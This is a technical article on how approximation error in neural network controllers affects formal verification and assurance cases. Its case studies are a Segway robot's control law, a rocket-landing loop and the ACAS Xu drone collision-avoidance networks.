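# Approximation error in neural network controllers: what it does to the formal verification of robots, and how assurance cases deal with it

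## Neural controllers, formal verification, and why the network never matches what was proved

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose output is a command to a robot or vehicle, such as a motor speed or a steering angle. Engineers train many of these networks to reproduce the outputs of an existing control law, optimisation program or table of decisions (the reference controller), usually because the network runs faster or takes up less memory. The network's behaviour is close to the reference controller's but almost never identical. The difference between their outputs for the same input is the approximation error, and ε is a bound on its worst case.

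Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. A proof that the original controller keeps a robot upright may not carry over to a network that approximates the controller. That depends on how large the approximation error is, where it occurs and how the robot responds to it. Proofs about the network itself avoid this problem but have other gaps.

### Controllers and the closed loop

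A controller repeatedly reads measurements, computes a command and sends it to the motors. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) write the motion of the machine as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state (positions, speeds), u is the command, and f is the plant model, the equations that represent the robot and its surroundings. If the command comes from a controller π, the equation becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), which is called the closed loop.

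An error in one command shifts the next state, and the controller then computes its next command from the shifted state. The deviations die out in some plants but grow from step to step in others, so a bound on the error of a single command is not enough to determine where the robot ends up.

The simplest reference controllers are formulas. A proportional-derivative controller, which can balance a two-wheeled robot, computes P·e + D·d, where e is the gap between the desired and measured angles, d is the change in that gap, and P and D are fixed numbers. Model predictive control takes far more computation because at every step the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of motion, applies the first command of the solution, and repeats the process with new measurements. Hertneck and colleagues call this computing effort a major drawback. They propose solving the problem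 offline for many states, training a network on the solutions, and running only the network on the robot.

### What a small ReLU network computes

A neural network consists of nodes in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, work through a layer of two nodes where both inputs are 1 and every weight is 0.5. The first node has a bias of 0.75 and outputs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75. The second has a bias of 0.8 and outputs 1.8. These two numbers are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's final outputs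 come close to a set of examples.

Three nodes are enough for a function with a recognisable shape. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the mathematics, write out the "hat function":

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) + 2·max(0, x − 1)

From x = 0 to x = ½, only the first term is active, and the output rises to 1. At x = ½ the second term becomes active and outweighs the first, so the output falls back to 0 at x = 1. From there, the third term keeps it at 0.

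A ReLU network of any size computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and larger networks have more kinks. As Liu and Liang (2019) explain in *Optimal Function Approximation with Relu Neural Networks*, the function is piecewise linear because a ReLU has two straight pieces, and adding, scaling or rectifying piecewise linear functions gives piecewise linear functions again. With two inputs, the pieces are flat facets.

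### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification of ordinary software assumes that a program's properties follow from its design and source code. This assumption fails for a learned system. As Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for assessing autonomous vehicles, the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it learns. The source code of a neural controller is little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, and the same loop can produce a good controller or a terrible one depending on the weights.

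Verification tools for networks therefore take the weights as input. Reluplex, an early and influential one, turns the network into a set of piecewise linear constraints, adds the property as further constraints, and searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property is proved for all of the infinitely many inputs in the stated range; otherwise, the input it finds is a counterexample. Khlaaf and Ryan caution that somebody must first write the requirement as mathematics, and that nobody knows how to do this for a task like recognising what a car's camera sees. It is easier for a network copied from a control law, because the control law is already mathematics. Attala and colleagues use the control law as the specification that the network has to meet.

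Every such proof is about a model and holds under assumptions. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the two main design-time methods, model checking (an exhaustive search through a model's states) and theorem proving, as working on abstractions of a system. Their results usually state that if certain conditions hold beforehand, certain others hold afterwards. The report also distinguishes two kinds of result about networks. Some concern the network alone, for example that its output stays within a given range for a given range of inputs. Others concern the states of a plant with the network in its feedback loop, and only these can establish that two cars never touch. Results of the second kind often rest on reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can reach. If that set contains no collision, no collision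 can occur in the model.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

A robot needs more than a proof to be approved for use. Regulators often require an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in the setting where people will use it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence can include test results, analyses and proofs, and the arguments are the reasons why it supports the claims.

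A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case, and engineers often phrase it with the word "unless". In their assurance case for a small drone, Gohar and colleagues claim that the battery holds enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only remove the grounds for believing it. The uncalibrated monitor is an undercutting defeater, because the battery may well hold enough charge but the monitor's reading is no longer good evidence that it does.

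Because of approximation error, a proof about a control law may not apply to the network that approximates it. Suppose the claim is that a robot stays upright and the evidence is a theorem about its control law, but the robot runs a network instead. The claim may still be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it for the network. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording defeaters in a standard form, lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim among the reasons worth recording, together with the assumptions that make the doubt plausible.

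### Four differences between the proof and the robot

Several different mismatches are called "approximation" in this field. They have different causes and remedies, and a bound on one does not bound the others.

The approximation error proper is the difference between the network and the reference controller. Attala and colleagues define a relation called conformance, which holds when the network behaves like the reference except that output values may be off by at most ε. They used it to transfer a proof about a Segway robot's control law to a network, but had to accept a tolerance on the motor speeds. Hertneck and colleagues instead design an optimising controller that stays stable under any command error up to a chosen bound. The guarantee then covers every network whose outputs stay within that bound of the controller's at all relevant states.

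The network also differs from the verifier's over-approximation of it. Exact analysis of a large network is slow, so many tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true outputs. For x between 0 and 1, the hat function's true outputs range from 0 to 1. A crude verifier that bounds each term separately gets 0 to 2 for the first term, −2 to 0 for the second and 0 for the third. These add up to a range from −2 to 2, because the method does not account for all three terms sharing the same x. The error is on the safe side, because if every output from −2 to 2 is harmless, the network is harmless too. But if an output of 1.5 would be dangerous, the verifier raises a false alarm, since the network never produces that output. Splitting the input range in half helps. The same method then gives exactly 0 to 1 on the left half, but it still gives −1 to 2 on the right half, where only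 finer splits tighten the range.

The network in a proof differs from the program that runs, partly because many proofs use exact real numbers while a processor rounds its results. Attala and colleagues used three versions of one small network, one with discretised values for a model checker, one with floating-point numbers for simulation and one with real numbers for the proof. Software faults can also make the program behave differently from the network that was verified. Khlaaf and Ryan cite a case in which a coding error produced a "not a number" value and the vehicle accelerated out of control. They also ran a bug-finding tool over the code of YOLO, an object-recognition network, and found unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights, which a proof about the correct weights would not cover.

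The plant model differs from the physical robot because it simplifies or omits friction, delay and wear. One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is a robot arm for gripping space debris. Its engineers had 20 requirements and checked the system with proofs, simulation and a physical testbed. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation. Machine learning was not central to that system, so the mismatch between model and robot is an older problem that also affects neural controllers.

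Engineers can eliminate the difference between the network and the reference controller by verifying the closed loop with the trained network itself in it. Proofs about the reference controller then no longer count, and a retrained network needs a new proof. The other three differences remain. Over-approximation makes the verifier's result less precise but never compromises safety, provided the tool is sound. Rounding, software faults and an inaccurate plant model can make the real robot behave worse than the verified model.

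### Why approximation is unavoidable in practice

By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any positive tolerance, there is a network that stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole range. This bounds the worst-case error, which is what a proof needs. One hidden layer is enough, and ReLU is a suitable activation.

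The universal approximation theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists. Jiao and colleagues note that the classical versions are qualitative and give no rates, so they leave open how large the network must be. Later results show that, for a target function with d inputs and s bounded derivatives, a ReLU network with N parameters can reach an error of roughly N^(−s/d). With one derivative and six inputs, halving the error then takes about 64 times as many parameters. This is the worst case for functions of that class, and a simple control law may need far fewer. These results don't show whether a particular training run has found such a network. Hertneck and colleagues accept that networks can approximate any sufficiently regular function "in principle", but say it is generally difficult to guarantee in advance that a learned one will stay within the required bound.

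Jiao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts: the best network of the chosen size may still miss the target, the training samples are finite in number, and the training algorithm may stop short of the best fit to those samples. They call only the first part "approximation error". Only the total error matters for a robot's behavior, and work on neural controllers uses the term for that total.

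#### A curve and a jump

For x² on the range from 0 to 1, simple arithmetic gives the part of the error that no training can remove. Over an interval of width h, the straight line joining the curve's end points lies above the curve, with the widest gap, h²/4, in the middle. Lowering the line by half that gap makes the error h²/8 at both ends and in the middle, and no other line has a smaller maximum error. With n equal segments, h is 1/n, so the smallest possible worst-case error is 1/(8n²), which agrees with the general formula that Liu and Liang prove for convex functions. This error is 0.00125 for ten segments and 0.0000125 for a hundred.

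A deeper network can have many more linear pieces with few extra nodes. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) describes a network that approximates x² by repeatedly feeding the hat function into itself, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Nine hidden layers, each with at most five nodes, give 512 pieces and an error just under one in a million. This is twice the smallest error possible with 512 pieces, because the pieces join points on the curve. No finite ReLU network can make the error zero, because its output is piecewise linear and x² is curved everywhere. The same holds for any control law that multiplies two measurements, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. But an error of one in a million would be smaller than the noise of most sensors, so curvature alone is probably not what makes ε large in practice.

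The error is worse where the reference jumps. Any continuous network, including a ReLU network, has a worst-case error near the jump of at least half the jump's size, however large the network is and however long it is trained. Suppose the reference outputs 0 for every x below a threshold and 1 for every x above it, as a rule that switches from "keep course" to "turn" might do. If the network outputs v at the threshold, its output is still nearly v immediately to the left and right. Its error therefore gets arbitrarily close to |v| on the left and |1 − v| on the right, and the larger of these is at least ½. The universal approximation theorem does not apply here because it covers only continuous functions.

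An engineer can narrow the region where the error is large. Two ReLU nodes produce a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 around the threshold. Over inputs from 0 to 1, the average error is 0.0025, but the worst is 0.5. Networks have a similar difficulty approximating tables for aircraft collision avoidance, whose cost functions are steep in places.

#### Average error and worst-case error

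Training lowers the average error over a set of samples, but a proof depends on the largest error over all inputs, including those between the samples. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, show this gap with the smooth function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). They trained a network on 1,000 samples drawn uniformly at random. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large, in regions so small that they are hardly visible in a plot of the whole function.

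They also proved that the gap isn't due only to the weakness of present training methods. A method that can reconstruct any ReLU network of a given shape from its values at sample points, to within 1/1024 everywhere, may need a huge number of samples. For three layers and coefficients of at most 2, it needs at least 9,216 samples with two inputs and about 1.36 billion with four. For seven layers and 15 inputs, the minimum exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. These bounds hold however the sample points are chosen. If a small average (mean-square) error is enough, the number of samples need only grow polynomially with the number of inputs.

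These figures apply to a method that must work for every function in the class and has only samples to go on. An engineer who copies a known control law has more information, and Berner and colleagues say that knowledge of the target may help if the algorithm uses it. The theorem rules out inferring a small ε from a good test score, but it does not show that any particular neural controller is inaccurate. A worst-case bound has to come from another source, such as an analysis of the weights. Attala and colleagues propose using the counterexamples from such an analysis in further training, which targets the worst errors directly.

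#### The exception: references made of straight pieces

Some reference controllers are continuous and piecewise linear, and a ReLU network can reproduce these exactly. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that every continuous piecewise linear function is the output of some ReLU network, and that a function of one input with p pieces needs at most p nodes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats ReLU networks and continuous piecewise linear functions as the same class. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that two hidden layers are enough for an exact network with up to 11 inputs.

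In the simplest case, the proportional-derivative law, a network can match the controller exactly. The law's output is z = P·e + D·d, and z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which is a network with two hidden nodes. An engineer can set its weights by hand, but the network then needs no training.

Training, however, may not find those weights. Berner and colleagues stress that a small network can represent some functions exactly that no algorithm can recover from a feasible number of samples. Finding the weights for a simple linear law is surely much easier than in their worst cases, but training still stops once the average error is small enough, usually before it reaches zero. The theory therefore sets no positive lower bound on ε for a linear reference. Any error left in the copy comes from the training or from a network with too few nodes.

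## A Segway robot whose control law was replaced by a network

Researchers at the University of York replaced one control law of a small two-wheeled robot with a neural network and proved a bound on the approximation error. The network has only two nodes and the reference controller is a one-line formula, so a reader can check most of the argument by hand. Attala and colleagues published the method in 2023. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) gives the longer proofs and the network's weights. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) changed some of the definitions and reported the numerical bound.

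### The robot and its software

The robot is an Osoyoo Segway, which has a motor for each wheel, a sensor board that measures tilt and rotation, and a clone of the Arduino Uno as its processor. *RoboStar demonstrator*, by Baxter and Cavalcanti, describes the C++ program that comes with it. A timer starts the control routine every 5 milliseconds. The routine computes an angle value, a speed value and a rotation value from the robot's angle, wheel speeds and rotation respectively. The left motor's speed is the angle value plus the speed value minus the rotation value, and the right motor's speed is the sum of all three. If the robot leans more than 30 degrees from the vertical, the routine sets both speeds to zero, which prevents erratic movements after a fall.

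The AnglePID component computes the angle value. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative, but the component has no integral part. It uses the proportional-derivative law P·error + D·difference, where the error is the measured tilt and the gyroscope supplies the difference.

The York group, RoboStar, has modelled this software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control programs. A RoboChart diagram shows controllers, the state machines inside them and the events they exchange. It represents the hardware only as a list of events and operations, such as receiving the current angle or setting the left motor's speed. The group's tool translates the diagram into process algebra, a mathematical notation for programs that communicate. This notation describes a component's behaviour by the sequences of events it can take part in and the events it may refuse at each point. One round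 of AnglePID is a sequence of three events: the error arrives, the difference arrives, and the output leaves.

In the original model, AnglePID was part of a larger state machine. The researchers moved it into its own controller and showed that the new model was equivalent to the old one. They then replaced that controller with a network, AnglePIDANN, which has the same two inputs and the same output. The rest of the diagram stayed the same.

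The method works only for reference controllers that read all their inputs, then produce all their outputs, and keep no memory between rounds. AnglePID meets this condition because it receives the difference as an input. The control law for the wheel speeds does not, because it keeps a running integral between calls. An engineer would have to compute the integral outside the network and pass it in.

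The Segway is a test case for a method meant for larger controllers. The network doesn't improve this robot, and it takes more computation than theKEEP original control law, which needs only two multiplications and an addition. In *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) list reasons against neural controllers, including the need for training data, possible instability and the difficulty of explaining what the network has learned. They add that in practice many robots use networks for particular tasks and leave safety-critical operations to conventional controllers.

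### Why a linear law still left an error

The weights in Attala's thesis define this function, where x₁ is the error and x₂ the difference:

h = max(0, 1.22838·x₁ + 0.132874·x₂ + 0.125424)

y = max(0, 0.744636·h − 0.107753)

The 2025 version of the model scales both inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before they enter the network, and scales the output back afterwards. Without this step the robot could never drive backwards, because the last ReLU makes negative outputs impossible. For inputs between 0 and 1, h is always positive, so the first ReLU has no effect and the two lines combine into one:

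y = max(0, 0.915·x₁ + 0.099·x₂ − 0.014)

The network is therefore linear itself, except in a small corner near x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the output stays at zero.

A network of this shape could have matched the law exactly. Suppose the law in scaled units is a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a and b positive. If the first node has weights a and b, the second has weight 1 and both biases are zero, the output equals the law everywhere in the range. The error therefore came from training, which ended near the right weights but not at them.

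The published proof condition contains P and D only as symbols, so the size of the error can't be calculated from the weights alone. For illustration, let the scaled law be 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂. The largest error then occurs at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where the law gives 0.1 and the network gives 0.0846. The difference of about 0.015 comes almost entirely from the network's constant term of −0.014, which a perfect copy of the law would not have.

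### From refinement to conformance

The usual way to compare two components in process algebra is refinement. A component refines a specification if the specification permits everything the component can do. With the illustrative law and inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, AnglePID outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.492. AnglePID does not permit the sequence that ends in 0.492, so the network does not refine it. Even a difference in the tenth decimal place would prevent refinement.

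Attala and colleagues once established refinement, in both directions, between the control law and the discretised version of the network they made for a model checker. This was a useful test of their translation into process algebra, but it is weak evidence about ε, because coarse rounding can turn two slightly different outputs into the same value.

The requirement is weaker for real numbers. In the 2025 definition, a network N conforms to a specification S, with tolerance ε on a set of channels C, if N refines a widened version of S. On the channels in C, the widened version also permits any value within ε of one that S permits. If S requires an output of 0.5 on one of these channels and ε is 0.085, the network may output anything from 0.415 to 0.585. Everything else must match exactly, including the order of events, the inputs the component accepts, and the values on all other channels.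 The 2023 definition applied the tolerance to every output. Naming the channels lets an engineer keep a stop signal exact while allowing a motor value to vary.

Development often starts from a loose specification, which engineers refine in steps until it is concrete enough to implement. The researchers prove that conformance to the last version implies conformance to the first, with the same tolerance ε, however many steps separate them. The original permits everything the refined version permits, so an output within ε of something the refined version permits is also within ε of something the original permits.

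Conformance itself is not transitive, as Attala acknowledges. If a retrained network stays within 0.085 of the old network, and the old network stays within 0.085 of the law, the new network may be 0.17 away from the law. Attala also acknowledges that conformance is not compositional in general, so a system made of conforming parts need not conform as a whole with the same ε. A later component could multiply the error by ten, or compare the value with a threshold and take a different branch.

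### The proof

The proof uses two programs, Isabelle and Marabou. Isabelle is a proof assistant, which checks mathematical proofs step by step, and it can be used to prove properties of the whole control program. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, is a solver that checks properties of the neural network alone.

1. RoboTool, the editor for RoboChart, checks the diagram, for example that the table of weights fits the number of nodes. It then generates a process-algebra description in which each node of the network is a small process that receives numbers, weights and adds them, applies the ReLU and passes on the result.
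2. The researchers express the network and AnglePID as logical contracts. These state which events may have happened at each point in a round and which event must be possible next.
3. A theorem reduces conformance to one inequality. Since the network and the law both read their inputs and then produce an output, it is enough to show that for all inputs in the range, their outputs differ by at most ε.
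4. A second theorem turns this inequality into questions for Marabou. It divides the range of each input into intervals and asks, for each part of the range, whether any input there takes the network's output too far from the law.
5. If Marabou finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample. If it finds none in any part of the range, the bound holds, and the researchers can use ε in Isabelle for proofs about the rest of the software.

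For the Segway, Attala and colleagues used 100 intervals between 0 and 1 and obtained ε = 0.085. If the scaled output also runs from 0 to 1, this is 8.5 per cent of the full range of the angle value. Marabou can't express "strictly more than ε", so it searches for an error of at least ε + δ, where δ = 0.000001. The proven bound is therefore 0.085001, which makes no practical difference.

The number of queries matters more. With two inputs, a complete check needs one query for every pair of intervals, as Attala and colleagues explained in 2023. For 100 intervals per input, that is 10,000 queries. In 2025, however, they describe one query per interval. If those 100 queries always put both inputs in the same interval, they would cover only the diagonal of the square of possible inputs, or one hundredth of its area. The theorem doesn't hold for such a partial check, so anyone relying on the figure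 of 0.085 should first confirm which queries Marabou answered.

The toolchain also has two unfinished links. The first is between RoboTool and Isabelle. RoboTool generates the process-algebra description automatically, but in 2025 people still translated it by hand into Isabelle's logic, while automation was in progress. A mistake in this translation would leave a valid proof about the wrong formula. The second link is between Marabou and Isabelle. Marabou can produce a certificate for each answer, and other tools could help Isabelle reconstruct it, but the researchers describe this as a step towards a future integration.

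### How the intervals enlarge ε

Marabou compares the network's output with the control law's values at the two ends of an interval, not at each input, so the provable ε is larger than the true error.

As an example, the law y = x takes values from 0.40 to 0.41 when x is between 0.40 and 0.41. With ε = 0.02, the 2025 condition requires the network's output to be at least 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39 and at most 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42 everywhere in that interval. The check is sound because any output between these limits is within 0.02 of every value the law takes there. But it is stricter than necessary, since it would reject an output of 0.425 at x = 0.41, which is only 0.015 from the law's value.

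Let e be the network's true worst error and w the amount by which the law rises across one part of the range. The check is certain to pass if ε is at least e + w. It fails for any ε noticeably below w, even if the network copies the law perfectly. With intervals of width 0.01, w is (P + D)/100 in scaled units, or 0.01 for the illustrative law. Doubling the number of intervals would halve w but require four times as many queries. The theorem also requires the law's output to rise with each input, which holds as long as P and D are positive.

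In 2023, Attala and colleagues had swapped the ends of the interval, so their condition allows outputs from 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 to 0.41 + 0.02 = 0.43 in the same example. A network that outputs 0.43 at x = 0.40 passes with an error of 0.03. The earlier check therefore guarantees only that the error is at most ε + w, while the lemma states a bound of ε. The 2025 version corrects this.

With the illustrative law and the weights from the thesis, the true error is about 0.015 and the intervals add 0.01, so the check would pass with an ε of about 0.025. The published value, 0.085, is more than three times as large. The real constants or the weights used in 2025 may differ from those in this calculation, or 0.085 may not be the smallest value that passes. Attala and colleagues say that Marabou can't find the smallest valid ε, and that they choose ε according to the needs of the system. The published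 value is best read as a tolerance that the network meets, and the network's worst error could be much smaller.

### What carries over to the robot's software

Before introducing the network, the researchers proved in Isabelle that the original control program sets both motor speeds to P times the robot's angle when P is the only nonzero constant in the control laws and the angle is within the permitted limits. With conformance established, the same result holds for the program with the network, except that the speeds may deviate within a tolerance.

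This tolerance stays small because the program only adds the angle value to the other two values. For the same sensor readings, an error of ε in the angle value therefore changes each motor speed by ε, after conversion to motor units. The rule that stops the motors beyond 30 degrees needs no tolerance, because it depends on the measured angle, not the network's output.

The original theorem holds for any non-zero P, but a trained network imitates the law for one particular P and D, so the theorem carries over only for constants with which someone has checked conformance. The network in the thesis gives some weight to the difference, so it seems to imitate a law with a non-zero D. The theorem above sets D to zero, so to use it an engineer would need a network trained and checked for that case.

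A much larger gap is that the verified model contains no plant model. It covers the events that the software exchanges with the hardware, but not the robot's mass, the motors' response or gravity. The proof therefore does not show that the robot stays upright with either the network or the original law. An ε of 0.085 allows the network to command 8.5 per cent of the full output range while the robot is standing still. Depending on the machine, the robot might then lean slightly, roll slowly across the floor or fall over. For an assurance case, the York result is good evidence that the new software does nearly what the old software did, but the claim that the robot balances needs separate evidence.

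### Two networks in a rocket-landing loop

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, include the plant in their analysis. They compare two neural controllers, with no conventional law as a reference, so that a safety proof can be reused after retraining. If the closed loop with the old network stays more than some distance from every unsafe state, and switching to the new network moves it by no more than that distance, the new loop is safe too.

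They point out that a bound on the difference for the same input is not enough for this, because after the first step the two plants are in different states and the networks no longer receive the same input. Habeeb and colleagues therefore define (L, ε)-conformance, which requires for all inputs x₁ and x₂ that

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

Here K₁ and K₂ are the two controllers, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the inputs are equal, the first term on the right is zero and only ε remains, as in the York definition.

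To check this property, they merge both networks into one that takes x₁ and x₂ and outputs two distances, the first between the inputs and the second between the original networks' outputs. ReLU nodes can compute these distances exactly, because |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a). A standard verification tool then searches for a case in which the second distance is at least ε plus L times the first.

The same construction would remove the loss that the intervals cause in the York proof. The Segway's law is linear, so a small ReLU network can represent it exactly. If an engineer merged that network with AnglePIDANN and gave both the same input, a solver could bound their difference directly, without using values at the ends of intervals.

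For a plant of the form x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), where A and B are fixed matrices, the bound on the deviation follows in a few lines. Let d(k) be the distance between the two plants' states after k steps. The commands differ by at most L·d(k) + ε, so

d(k+1) ≤ h·d(k) + ‖B‖·ε, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both plants start in the same state, so d(0) is zero, and adding up the steps gives d(k) ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(1 − hᵏ)/(1 − h) if h is not 1.

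Habeeb and colleagues tried this on a simulated rocket landing. The state is the rocket's height and velocity, and networks trained by reinforcement learning set the thrust. They used two versions of the plant, both with ‖B‖ = 0.1, but with ‖A‖ = 1.001 in the first and 0.801 in the second. With L = 1 and ε = 2, the bound after ten steps is 3.20 for the first plant and 1.3079 for the second. The real deviations in their runs were always smaller than the bound, and the gap was wider for the first plant. For that plant, h is 1.101, so the bound keeps growing and reaches nearly 30,000 after 100 steps, far more than the rocket's starting height of 60. For the second plant, h is 0.901, and the bound never exceeds about 2.

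They also found that the tool usually needed only seconds to show that two networks did not conform, since one counterexample is enough. Proving conformance took longer, and the time increased with network size. When two networks conformed for several combinations of L and ε, the smallest L gave the tightest bound on the deviation.

The York result already implies this stronger property. Between two different inputs, the law's output changes by at most the larger of P and D times the distance between them, and the network's output is within ε of the law's for the same input. AnglePID and AnglePIDANN are therefore (L, ε)-conformant, with L equal to the larger of P and D, within the range of inputs that the proof covers. An engineer with a linear plant model of the Segway near its upright position could use these values directly in the formula.

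The result would be of little use beyond a few steps. A Segway without a controller falls over, so its ‖A‖ is greater than 1, and h is therefore greater than 1 for any network. The bound then grows at every step, even if the robot balances. A balancing controller pushes against the fall, but the formula adds its reaction to the plant's amplification of a deviation, as if both always pushed in the same direction.

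## Drone collision avoidance: networks that passed their checks and still allowed collisions

A small error in the output of the Segway's network changes the motor speed only slightly. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, selects one of five commands, so a small error in a network's output can replace a left turn with a right turn. Its prototype networks did well in simulation and became a standard test for verification tools, but a search of complete encounters later found collisions, usually within a minute.

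### The decision table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The choice depends on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory.

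Engineers compute the advisories in advance (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). They divide the possible situations into a grid and assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A program works backwards in time from the collision and calculates the expected total penalty of each advisory at each grid point, allowing for slow pilots and random accelerations by the intruder. In flight, the system looks up the expected penalties of the five advisories and selects the advisory with the lowest.

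The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers downsampled it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million grid points, with five costs each, still took up more than 2 gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) aimed for less than 120 megabytes, so that the system could run on older aircraft computers without the costly certification of new hardware. Even the latest versions of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026).

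In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with a network of 600,000 parameters (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The network needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, but each evaluation took about 100 times as long as a table lookup. The later prototype has 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, and only one of them runs at each step. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes 13,305 parameters. Together the 45 networks have just under 600,000, so the prototype needs about as much memory as the single large network.

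### How a small error changes the command

If each of the network's five costs is within ε of the table's, the network can select a different advisory only where the table's lowest cost and another cost are at most 2ε apart. For example, if the table gives 10.00 for a strong left turn and 10.10 for a strong right turn, a network with errors of 0.06 can output 10.06 and 10.04. The drone then turns right instead of left, a difference of 6 degrees per second in turn rate. A smaller ε makes such cases rarer but does not reduce this difference. A conformance proof like the one for the Segway would therefore bound the error in the costs but not in the turn rate.

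Such a swap of advisories raises the cost in the table by at most 2ε. But each cost is an average over many ways the encounter might continue, and some of those may end in a collision.

Julian and colleagues tried to prevent swaps by increasing the training penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90–94 per cent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74 per cent with the ordinary squared error. Over all grid points, most of which need no turn, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent.

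The small networks seem to be less accurate. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the certified ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99 per cent of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70 per cent of those where the tables require a turn. Part of this disagreement may come from the tables rather than the training, because the networks probably imitate a different version. The certified tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the table behind the prototype had 120 million in total.

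### The first test: 1.5 million simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues tested the table and their large network on the same 1.5 million encounters, drawn from a statistical model of air traffic, with sensor noise. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision. The later studies of these networks also count near mid-air collisions as "collisions", though most check only the horizontal distance.

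The probability of a near collision was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the network, about 18 per cent lower. The network also issued fewer alerts and reversed its advisories less often. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoothing. Its output varies continuously and sometimes triggers an alert slightly earlier, whereas the table lookup uses the nearest grid point. In one encounter they plot, the table's advisory changes direction too late and the aircraft nearly collide, while the network's earlier turn prevents this.

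Approximation error therefore did no harm on average in this test, and may have helped. Julian and colleagues caution that the test encounters were mostly near misses and that the reduction in alerts may not hold for ordinary traffic. The test used the single large network. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen reported that a later version with several smaller networks did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one operational measure.

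### Properties of one decision and of a whole encounter

Simulation covers only a finite number of encounters, so researchers also tried to prove properties of the networks. Ten such properties were introduced with Reluplex, the solver mentioned earlier. One requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These properties are called open-loop because each concerns a single evaluation of a network and leaves out how the aircraft then move. The ten became a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

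The system should ensure that no encounter ends in a collision. This is a closed-loop property, and open-loop properties do not imply it. A network may correctly output a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, but the turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the open-loop properties "only sanity checks".

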